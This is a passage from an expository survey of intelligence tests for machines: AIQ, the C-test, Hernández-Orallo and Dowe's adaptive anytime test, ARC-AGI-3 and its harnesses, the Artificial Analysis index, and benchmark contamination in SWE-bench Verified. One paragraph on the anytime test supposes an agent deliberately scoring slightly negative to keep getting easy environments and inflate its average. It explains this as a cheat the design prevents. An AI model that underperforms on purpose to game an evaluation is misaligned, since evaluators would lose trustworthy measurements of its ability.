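AIQ is therefore an adaptive procedure that estimates a fixed average. Like adaptive tests based on item response theory, it concentrates on tasks whose results are hard to predict. On a pass/fail task, the outcome varies most when the chance of success is one half, which is also where Fisher information peaks in the Rasch model. An item response model then uses the difficulty of the chosen items to estimate an ability, whereas AIQ restores the original weights to cancel the effect of its choices. Adaptation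 makes the AIQ estimate more precise for the same number of runs, but it does not change the meaning of the score, including its dependence on BF.

### Attempts to reproduce and extend AIQ

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments with the published code and newly generated programs. The simple agents performed much as before. In slides from an earlier stage of the work, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) reported that their scores differed from the originals by at most 1.4 points on a scale from −100 to +100. MC-AIXI was less stable, scoring 3.5 points higher than in the original at 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower at 100,000, with a margin of error of ±1.8 points. These differences may have arisen because Legg and Veness had not published the settings they used for MC-AIXI.

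According to the slides, a larger set of symbols lowered every agent's score except Freq's, with MC-AIXI's falling especially far, and changed the order of the agents from the original result. Vadinský suggests that he may have tuned the agents' settings too closely to the five-symbol machine. If so, the new order reflects the tuning more than the agents themselves. Even so, a modest change to the reference machine reordered real algorithms without the contrived environments in Leike and Hutter's proofs. Longer observations made no significant difference, although they affected MC-AIXI somewhat.

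Tuning greatly affected the scores. Vadinský ran MC-AIXI with 840 combinations of settings in episodes of 100,000 cycles, and the average score was 47.5. Versions that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and the rest averaged 49.5. When he grouped the combinations by their most important settings, the group averages ranged from 26.8 to 51.9. An AIQ score for MC-AIXI therefore means little without the settings used. In the 2018 paper, Vadinský judges the test reliable overall but finds only small differences between agents, and he suspects that the test's environments may not yet be complex enough to separate them.

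Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, added Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), two methods from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns how to act from rewards. With enough training, their best scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, a method from 1989. With little training, the gaps were large, because both methods started lower than Q-learning and PPO improved faster than VPG. A tester would therefore call these agents about equal after long episodes but not after short ones.

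## The anytime intelligence test: an adaptive answer to the universal average

AIQ adapts which environments it samples but keeps the weights of the universal distribution. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe objected to those weights. Their anytime intelligence test, published in 2010, moves an agent to more complex environments when it does well and to simpler ones when it does badly. A tester can stop the test at any moment and get a score. The test grew out of an earlier one made of letter puzzles.

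### Letter series with a computed difficulty

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado published in 1998, asks the test-taker to continue a series of letters. Each series has a rating k, which is its Kt complexity (program length plus the logarithm of running time). These are three of the items:

| Rating k | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
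| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series advances three letters at a time. The second interleaves a series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) with one that skips every other letter (a, c, e, g). The pattern in the third is much harder to see. One that fits divides the series into the blocks cab, dbcc and ecddd, where each block shifts the previous one forward one letter and repeats the last letter once more.

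The designers kept only series whose shortest pattern had no alternative of similar complexity, so that each series had one defensible answer. They used difficulty ratings from 7 to 14, because anything below 7 looked trivial and anything above 14 was hard even for them. They calculated the ratings instead of estimating them from test results, so the ratings were available before anyone had seen the items.

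People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the experimental procedure amateur and note that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. Still, they had a mathematically defined test that seemed to agree with IQ, and they planned to give it to machines next.

### The program that passed IQ tests

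A student project described in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) upset the plan. A third-year undergraduate spent a quarter of a semester writing the program, which had about 960 lines and a list of 25,143 words. It could handle two common kinds of question: those asking for a missing letter or number, and those asking for a prefix or suffix that completes several words. For the first kind, it checked a short list of patterns, such as arithmetic progressions (7, 10, 13, 16), squares and Fibonacci numbers. On all other questions, it received the average score for a random guess. It still beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests and did slightly better than people on the C-test, solving even some items with high ratings.

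Nobody thought the program was intelligent. People who are good at completing series tend to be good at many other mental tasks, so psychologists can use a few puzzles to measure broad mental ability. But a program can complete series well without being good at those other tasks.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman doubted that machines were close to passing. In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he offered to have experts assemble new intelligence tests and give Watson a real IQ score. His challenge had an easier level, at which programmers know the types of test in advance, and a harder one, at which they don't. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that such a panel could find questions that people can answer and the 960-line program can't. But somebody would then improve the program, and the panel would have to look for new questions. Like a CAPTCHA, the distorted text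 that websites use to keep out automated visitors, such a test would separate people from the machines of the day rather than measure intelligence. Their argument seems right for any fixed set of question types, but the program is weak evidence about Detterman's harder level, because its programmer had studied the common formats.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also argued that the difficulty of an item for machines must come from theory. A psychologist can call an item hard because few people solve it, but machines have no natural population to count, and the idea of an average machine makes little sense. A programmer can also build a machine that fails easy items and solves hard ones. Testers have since calibrated items on groups of language models, as Sun and colleagues did with 12, but the resulting difficulties depend on which models they include.

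### The case against sampling from the universal distribution

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence applies to any agent and needs no population. One could turn it into a test by drawing environments at random, as AIQ did in 2011, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued in 2010 that this would waste most of the test. An environment of complexity 1 would come up half the time. If the tester forbids repeats, the sample becomes little more than a list of environments in order of complexity. They estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight.

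That figure fits the assumption that the environments at each level of complexity together hold half as much weight as those at the level below, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 is about 94%. A real reference machine may spread the weight more widely, because there are more long programs than short ones. In Legg and Veness's sample of BF programs, more than 60% had over ten symbols, each worth about three bits, although some of those will behave exactly like shorter programs. The weight still leans towards simple environments, but how far depends on the machine.

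Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also doubted that the universal average should, in principle, give more weight to simple environments. Suppose one agent solves every environment with a complexity below 20 bits and none above, while another does reasonably well at every level of complexity. The universal average favours the first agent, but they saw no good reason to call it more intelligent. Bill Hibbard had proposed excluding all environments below a minimum complexity. They replied that nobody knows where to set the minimum, and that a test needs simple environments to measure weak agents.

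An environment can be complex without being difficult, as Legg and Hutter had noted. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, an environment behaves without any pattern for 1,000 cycles and then repeats forever. Its description is long, but an agent with a good memory only has to notice the repetition. In another example, an agent can reach the complicated region only through one particular sequence of n actions out of 2ⁿ, so nearly every agent meets only the simple part.

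Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought it was safe to infer that an environment with low complexity will look simple. Legg and Hutter's factoring environment, which has low complexity but is hard, counts against this. So does Go, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves mention as having very simple rules and elaborate play. These examples are awkward for a test that uses complexity to rank difficulty.

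### Four repairs to the environments

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and a short program can also take hours to respond, which would make it useless in a test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace it with a measure they call Ktmax:

Ktmax(μ, n) = the smallest value, over all programs p that produce μ, of length(p) + log(longest response time of p in the first n cycles)

With base-2 logarithms, an environment whose best program is 20 bits long and responds within 1,024 computing steps has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. Doubling the response time adds one bit. The limit of n cycles keeps the measure finite for environments that get slower as they run, such as one whose output in cycle i depends on whether i is prime.

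Many environments are also useless for comparing agents, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments to be *reward-sensitive*: at any point, the agent must have two sequences of up to n actions that lead to different total rewards. This condition still allows a bad move to do permanent damage. Draughts fails the condition, because in some positions every move loses. A scoring rule that treats losing in 45 moves as better than losing in 25 would fix that.

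The third repair makes rewards run from −1 to 1 and requires environments to be *balanced*, meaning that an agent acting at random averages zero. In one example, a robot faces three cells, each with a button. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. The robot gains 1 for pressing the white ball's button and loses 1 for pressing the black ball's. The four equally likely arrangements, with 0 for the empty cell, are 0WB, 0BW, W0B and WB0. Always pressing the first button earns 1/2 on average, since the white ball is there half the time and the black ball never is. Always pressing the second, or always pressing the third, earns −1/4. Random pressing averages these three results, which gives 0, while a robot that always presses the white ball's button earns 1.

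Reward sensitivity rules out the permanent heaven and hell that Leike and Hutter later used against the universal average, but it allows environments that are nearly the same. For example, the first move could determine whether the agent's rewards are always high (0.99 or 1) or always low (−1 or −0.99), with its later actions deciding only which of the two values it gets. This environment is reward-sensitive, and it is also balanced if a random agent is equally likely to get either outcome. In a footnote, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest requiring a minimum difference between the totals, which would exclude some of these environments.

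Finally, the score in each environment is the average reward per action. Legg and Hutter had capped the total reward at 1, and a capped total divided by an ever larger number of actions approaches zero. Without the cap, an average works, but a fast agent could raise its score by acting at random until it gets lucky and then stopping. To prevent this, the test counts fewer of an agent's actions the longer it sits idle. If the last of n actions came at time t in a slot of length τ, only the first n · t/τ rewards count, rounded down. If an agent makes ten moves in the first minute of a ten-minute slot and then rests, only its first reward counts.

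### The algorithm

The test runs a loop like the one in adaptive item tests, but it uses environments instead of items and never estimates an ability. It tracks a complexity level ξ (initially 1), a time limit τ (initially one microsecond) and a running total of rewards (initially 0).

1. Pick an environment that the agent has not yet seen, with complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If there are none left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
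2. Let the agent act until the time limit runs out, and calculate its average reward r.
3. Add r to the total.
4. Multiply ξ by 1 + r/2.
5. Multiply τ by 1.5.
6. Return to step 1. When the tester stops the test, divide the total by the number of environments.

A perfect reward of 1 raises the complexity level by half, and a reward of −1 cuts it by half. The time limit grows by half after every environment, whatever the agent earned, because complex environments take longer to learn. Stopping early gives the same kind of score, but a less reliable one, because it is based on fewer and shorter trials. The test starts at the lowest complexity and the shortest time, whereas adaptive tests for people usually start in the middle of the ability range, because a tester who knows nothing about an agent can't tell where the middle is.

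The trace below starts later, at ξ = 4 and τ = 10 seconds, and uses invented rewards for a strong agent and a weak one.

| Environment | Time limit | Strong agent: level | Strong agent: reward | Weak agent: level | Weak agent: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15 s | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 23 s | 7.8 | 0.7 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 34 s | 10.6 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
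| 5 | 51 s | 13.8 | 0.5 | 4.8 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 76 s | 17.2 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

After three and a half minutes the strong agent has an average of 0.63 and would next face an environment at level 20.6. The weak agent has an average of 0.05 and is still at level 4.5. If the tester had stopped after two environments, the scores would have been 0.8 and 0.2.

The score is a plain average, with no explicit credit for reaching level 17. It still reflects how far the agent has climbed, because each reward also moves the level. This avoids the problem with averaging over adapted items, where strong and weak test-takers both end up near 50%. When rewards are small, their total is roughly 2 · ln(final level / starting level). This gives 3.3 for the strong agent (the actual total is 3.8) and 0.25 for the weak agent (actual 0.3). So if two agents have played the same number of environments, the one with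 the higher score has usually reached the higher level.

The same link discourages cheating. If any negative reward lowered the level, an agent could score 1 in an easy environment, deliberately score −0.01 to get another easy one, and average about 0.5 forever. Under the actual rule, it must score −0.67 to undo the rise from a perfect score, so it averages only 0.17. It will also eventually run out of easy environments. Even an agent that acts at random will reach high levels once it has used them up, so the level alone is a poor measure.

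The meaning of the score in a very long test depends on the assumption that any intelligent agent will keep earning slightly more than zero however complex the environments become. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect this because complex environments contain simple patterns that an agent can exploit. If they are right, the complexity level rises without limit, and the agent's average reward settles at whatever it earns in enormously complex environments. If instead each agent has a level beyond which it does no better than chance, the complexity will hover around that level and the average will fall to near zero, however high the level is. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that they have not confirmed the assumption for Ktmax.

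The microsecond start also heavily penalizes slow agents. Suppose a person needs four seconds for each action. The first 38 environments last ten seconds altogether, and the person has no time to act in any of them, so each contributes a zero. After about 21 minutes the test has run through 50 environments, and even perfect play in the last 12 gives a score of only 0.24. The test would have to run for about a year and a half before the zeros made up just half of the results. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe correctly say that speed matters less in longer tests, but its effect fades extremely slowly. They allow a later start if the tester already knows something about the agent. They also offer a version that counts actions instead of seconds, and suggest running both because an agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the other is intelligent but slow.

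### Trials with people and programs

The first trials of these ideas were not adaptive. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a fixed series of seven environments to 20 members of a university department, aged between 20 and 50, and to Q-learning, one of the learning methods in the AIQ experiments. Each environment was a network of cells, from three in the first to nine in the last. Two objects, Good and Evil, moved around it in the same repeating sequence from different starting cells. The agent received positive rewards for landing on Good and negative ones for landing on Evil, and had to work out which was which. The environments allowed between 20 and 80 moves each, 350 in all, so that a person could finish in about 20 minutes. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull would have revealed which object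 was Evil.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.51). There were only twenty pairs, but the published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference, so the data are consistent with a human lead of at most about 0.05.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took it for granted that Q-learning is not as intelligent as a university lecturer, and concluded from the results that the test was probably not general enough. Some features of the trial helped the program. The team had chosen the program's settings from 400 combinations, each tried on 1,000 sessions in random environments, while the people had no such preparation. Good and Evil never reacted to the agent, and little that people learned in one environment helped them in the next. But the researchers mainly blamed the distribution of environments. They argued that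 a universal distribution favours very simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction or for knowledge that builds up over time.

This reasoning judges the test by a belief about the agents, as the argument over the 960-line program did. That is a fair way to check a new instrument, and thermometers also had to agree with the obvious cases. But it means the trial gives no independent evidence about how people and programs compare in general intelligence.

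The trial also provides some evidence that more complex environments are harder. The team approximated each environment's complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people, so complexity accounted for about 20% of the variation in the program's rewards and 7% in people's. Short trials are noisy, and longer ones might show a stronger relation. But an adaptive test that used this measure to choose environments for people would often have chosen ones of the wrong difficulty.

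A second trial gave programs much more time. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps per environment alongside three agents that do not learn. One moved at random. A "trivial follower" stepped onto Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and otherwise moved at random while trying to avoid Evil. An "oracle" had access to Good's next position. In one eight-cell environment, the random agent averaged 0, the follower nearly 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. Q-learning started slowly and overtook the follower only later.

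Over hundreds of environments, Q-learning's rewards fell clearly as complexity rose, while those of the other three agents barely changed. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues see this as support for the theory. The result does support it for a learning program, but is less encouraging for a scale of difficulty common to all agents, because an agent that just follows Good finds a long, irregular path no harder than a short one, even though the long path is hard to learn.

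*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012) acknowledged that the project's prototype still did not adapt to the subject, and called the choice of a suitable, unbiased class of environments a major open problem. In other experiments, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo had simple learning programs compete or cooperate with each other, to look for a distribution with more social environments.

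### Does adapting remove the choice of distribution?

The universal average uses a formula to decide how much each level of complexity counts, whereas the anytime test uses the agent's own results. The tester therefore no longer has to choose between favouring simple environments and favouring complex ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe present this as one of the main advantages of adapting the test.

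But someone still has to write the program that generates the environments. In the two trials, every environment involved finding one object and avoiding another on a network of at most nine cells. The follower earned nearly 0.5 in one trial with a rule that would be worthless outside this family of tasks. If its reward stayed at 0.5 whatever the complexity, the adaptive version would keep raising its level by 25% after every environment indefinitely, while a program that really learned fell behind. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe sketch several other generators, including a pool of 90 games from a competition for game-playing programs and a generator that produces finite automata. The algorithm doesn't ensure that agents would rank in the same order on all of them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that the choice of reference machine can bias the result, and here the generator serves as the reference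 machine.

Adapting also makes the complexity ratings matter more. When every agent plays the same environments, a wrong rating changes the same weight for every agent. In an adaptive test, two agents at different levels may have no environments in common, so comparing them relies on the ratings being right. Item response models have the same weakness, but they estimate difficulty from how test-takers did. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe leave open whether anyone could derive an item response curve from an environment's description alone, which would allow a proper adaptive test without earlier test-takers.

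## Fixed benchmark averages in use: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and ARC-AGI

A fixed set of tasks gives every system the same test, so comparing two systems doesn't require the difficulty ratings that the anytime test relies on. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on nine such tests, covering office work, programming, science and general knowledge. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles and games meant to be new to every system.

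### The nine tests in the index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company describes it as a measure of capability on tasks that reflect how people use models today. Its published methodology divides the tests into four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the system has to do | Tasks | Weight |
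|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for simulated business projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated office apps | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source code in a way its maintainer would accept | 132 | 15% |
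| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands into a computer | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows in the same way | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) and avoid guessing when it doesn't know (5%) | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions from many fields | 1,000 | 10% |

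Artificial Analysis's reasons for version 5 mostly concern which tests to include. It wanted tests on which the best models still have plenty of room to improve, and items that developers could not have trained on. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now carry 60% of the weight. The announcement does not derive the equal 25% weights from data on how people use models. These weights are a sensible default, but they make one CritPt problem count 50 times as much as one AA-Omniscience question.

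The AA-Briefcase score is based on an Elo rating, the kind chess players have, rather than the percentage of tasks solved. Judges compare pairs of submissions, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into ratings. The index subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000, so the 1,812 that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had at the launch becomes 66%. In an Elo system, the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings, much as the chance of success in the Rasch model depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. This fixed average therefore already contains something like an ability estimate. The score's effect on the average depends on the divisor as well as the official weight, because dividing by 1,000 instead would double every gap between models' scores.

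Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second at about 62, a figure calculated from the five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon follows with 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.

### How other weights would change the order

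At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. The announcement gives both models' results on four tests that together carry half the weight. Multiplying the difference between the models' scores on each test by that test's weight gives its contribution to Opus's lead. The rest of the lead must come from the other five tests.

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Contribution to Opus's lead |
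|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 42 | +0.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 64 | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 63 | −0.6 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 72 | −1.1 |
| Other five tests | 50% | | | +1.7 |
| Index | 100% | 58 | 57 | +1.0 |

Whether Astra or Opus ranks first depends on how much science counts. Astra leads by 6.8 points in the science category, while Opus leads by an average of 3.6 in the other three. If science counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, Astra would win by about half a point. The two would tie with science at about 35%, but because the published totals are rounded, the true tie could lie anywhere from 25% to 42%. Astra's CritPt result comes from its "high" effort setting, whereas its other results come from the "max" setting. If it did worse on CritPt at max, science would need more weight to produce a tie.

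Weights within a test also affect the scores. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning, and both models get 78% of those right. They differ only on the knowledge half, where Opus scores 58% and Astra 50%. Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and any of the six would top the index if a test it led carried all the weight.

Sampling error is another reason not to read much into a one-point lead. The coding and science tests make up half the index but contain only 308 tasks between them. If those tasks are a sample from a wider population and a model solves about 60% of them, they alone give the model's index score a standard error of up to 1.5 points.

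### Chollet's objection: skill can be bought

All nine tests measure what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. François Chollet, the software engineer who created ARC-AGI, criticised this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task depends on prior knowledge and practice as well as intelligence. Developers who know the task in advance can achieve almost any level of skill by supplying enough knowledge and training data. IBM's programmers built a great deal of chess knowledge into Deep Blue. The student who wrote the 960-line program that passed IQ tests also built in knowledge of the task, with far fewer resources. Even a program that only looks up the most similar stored case can do well if it has enough examples.

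Legg and Hutter did not mind if an agent succeeded by using an enormous table. Chollet does, because a table stops working when the task changes. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start, what experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Leaving out some weights, the core of his formula for a single task is

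efficiency = GD / (P + E)

Each term is a fraction of the information in the shortest program that solves the task at the required level. GD (*generalisation difficulty*) is the part missing from the shortest program for the training examples. P is the part the system already had (its *priors*), and E is the relevant part it got from experience.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long and the best program for the training examples supplies 40 of them, so GD is 0.6. Two systems reach the required skill, and each gets 20 relevant bits from practice. The first had 10 bits of the solution built in, so its efficiency is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second had 40 bits built in, so its efficiency is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. An ordinary benchmark would give both systems the same score.

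The full definition averages this quantity over the training the system might receive and over all the tasks in the scope, weighting each task by how much it matters. So it is still an average over a task distribution. It also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so it has the same problems as Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet offers a different quantity to average and acknowledges that somebody has to choose the tasks and their weights.

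### Why a human scope?

Chollet rejects the universal scope that Legg and Hutter proposed. He takes the "no free lunch" theorem to imply that every intelligence, including human intelligence, must be specialised for some problems. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page but very bad at finding the longest one, even though the two problems look almost the same mathematically. Where Legg and Hutter favoured simple problems, Chollet chooses problems that matter to people, because human intelligence is the only kind that test-makers know well enough to recognise and measure. "General" therefore means roughly "as general as a person", and a system that excelled at problems foreign to people would get no credit for it.

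A human scope also makes it easier to control for prior knowledge. Chollet limits his tasks to what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people have from infancy or acquire very early. It covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. In the first ARC puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practising on old puzzles should help only a little with new ones.

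### How ARC-AGI-3 works and what current models score

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and replaces the puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out what the actions do by trying them, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there.

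The score compares the number of actions an agent uses on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. At launch, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, squared the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that needed twice as many actions as the baseline got a quarter of the credit for the level.

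At launch, the best verified score was 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports results for the next model with two different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

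| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter in December. That month, the best score on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, was 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

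The adapter behind Astra's higher score knows nothing about the games and mostly stops the model from losing its own work, so Constantin (2026) goes too far in crediting that score to the software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The criticism applies better to some other harnesses, such as one by Zeng and colleagues that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% in the official test and 95.35% with this harness. Telling a model how to investigate a game gives it prior knowledge, which Chollet wanted to control for. Zeng and colleagues also reran games that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore describes a model together with its harness, even though every system plays the same games.

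Counting actions measures part of intelligence as Chollet defined it, because it tracks how much experience an agent needs within a game, but it leaves out experience from before the game. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would get the same score for the same moves as one that had never seen anything like them. ARC Prize relies on hidden games to limit the advantage of prior practice. Chollet had already acknowledged in 2019 that the first ARC did not measure how hard it was to generalise to its tasks. A score near 100% is good evidence that a system can learn this kind of game as efficiently as people do, but it does not establish whether the system can learn other things as efficiently.

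### What a fixed set does well

A score on a single fixed test is easy to interpret without a statistical model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode, which means it earned an average of 46% of the available credit for changes to real code. Because every model attempts the same tasks, their scores can be compared without showing that each model faced equally hard items. Developers can also repeat the test after changing a model and see which tasks it gained or lost. If an index's component scores are public, readers can choose different weights, as in the comparison of Opus and Astra.

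The combined score is harder to interpret than the individual test results. It mixes success rates, a rescaled Elo rating and a measure of how often a model avoids guessing, so Fable 5.2's 65 does not mean that it completed 65% of any kind of task. Raschka (2026) publishes separate figures for each category alongside the total. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26 but scores about 41 on knowledge work and 13 on science, so someone who wanted it for office work would learn little from the total.

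### Floors and ceilings

A fixed set of tasks separates systems only within a limited range of ability. In March 2026, nearly every model scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so the test could hardly rank them. By September, the adapter had moved Astra near the top of the scale. Raising Astra's effort from medium to max added 24 points with the standard harness, but with the adapter all four effort settings scored within 1.5 points of each other. Adaptive tests address this problem by avoiding items that are much too easy or much too hard.

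Test-makers can restore some of the range by removing items that every strong system solves. The index uses 40 of CritPt's 70 problems, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 72% to 61% on the remaining 40. If both models solved the other 30 every time, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%, so removing the easy problems would nearly double the gap. This resembles an adaptive test that chooses its items once, for the strongest test-takers. Weaker systems then score near the bottom of the scale. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, most of the models with downloadable weights that Artificial Analysis tested score below 10%.

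Whole tests lose their usefulness in the same way. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 of the index, released in January 2026, dropped three well-known tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In September, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, because the best models had reached its ceiling.

### Leaked and faulty items

SWE-bench Verified shows how leaked items and faulty ones can make each other worse. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the system has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after professional developers screened the problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. For a time it was the standard measure of how well models could program.

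In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that one of its earlier models did not solve reliably, and found material faults in 59% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of fixing the problem, for example by requiring a function name that was not in the description. Others checked for features that the description did not include. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce details of the original fixes, which showed that the models had been trained on some of the problems.

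The audit implies that about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models already scored about 81%, so a model that hadn't memorized the original fixes had little room left to improve. But a model that had memorized them could supply the function names that the tests required. A higher score near the top of the scale might therefore reflect more memorized answers rather than better programming.

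Keeping items private makes leaks less likely, so Artificial Analysis has moved most of the index's weight to tests with hidden questions or answers. Leaks are still possible, and ARC Prize calls its main test set "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the games to the company that runs it. Private items are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the problems and tests were public, and even then, faults remained after the first screening and about 18 months of heavy use.

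### Revisions break the comparison over time

Replacing worn-out items keeps a test useful, but the new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 when the model came out on 9 June 2026. The same model scored 60 on version 4.1 of the index, introduced a week later, and 50 on version 4.3, in September. The scores fell because the tests had become harder.

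Revisions to the index can change the gaps between models, which does more harm than lowering every score by the same amount. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Days later, Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, level with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of Sol. The change from version 4.3 to version 5 widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model from 3 points to 12. Because the test changed, the wider gap isn't evidence that open models fell behind.

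Even the same questions can produce different scores if the marking changes. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly. Raschka therefore stores the index version and date with every score, and keeps results from versions 4.3 and 5 apart. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index addresses the same problem by fitting a statistical model to results from many benchmarks.

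## Adaptive tests of language models: Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS

Adaptive tests can separate systems over a wider range of ability than fixed benchmarks can, but they need a calibrated item bank. Public leaderboards provide most of the data needed to build one for language models, because they record how thousands of models answered the same questions. In 2025, two research groups used one of these leaderboards to build the adaptive tests Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS.

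### Items that better systems get wrong

Machine learning researchers first applied item response theory to classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues set out the approach in 2016, treating each example in a dataset as an item and each classifier as a test-taker. Later work, such as *Decoding machine learning benchmarks* (2020), followed the same approach.

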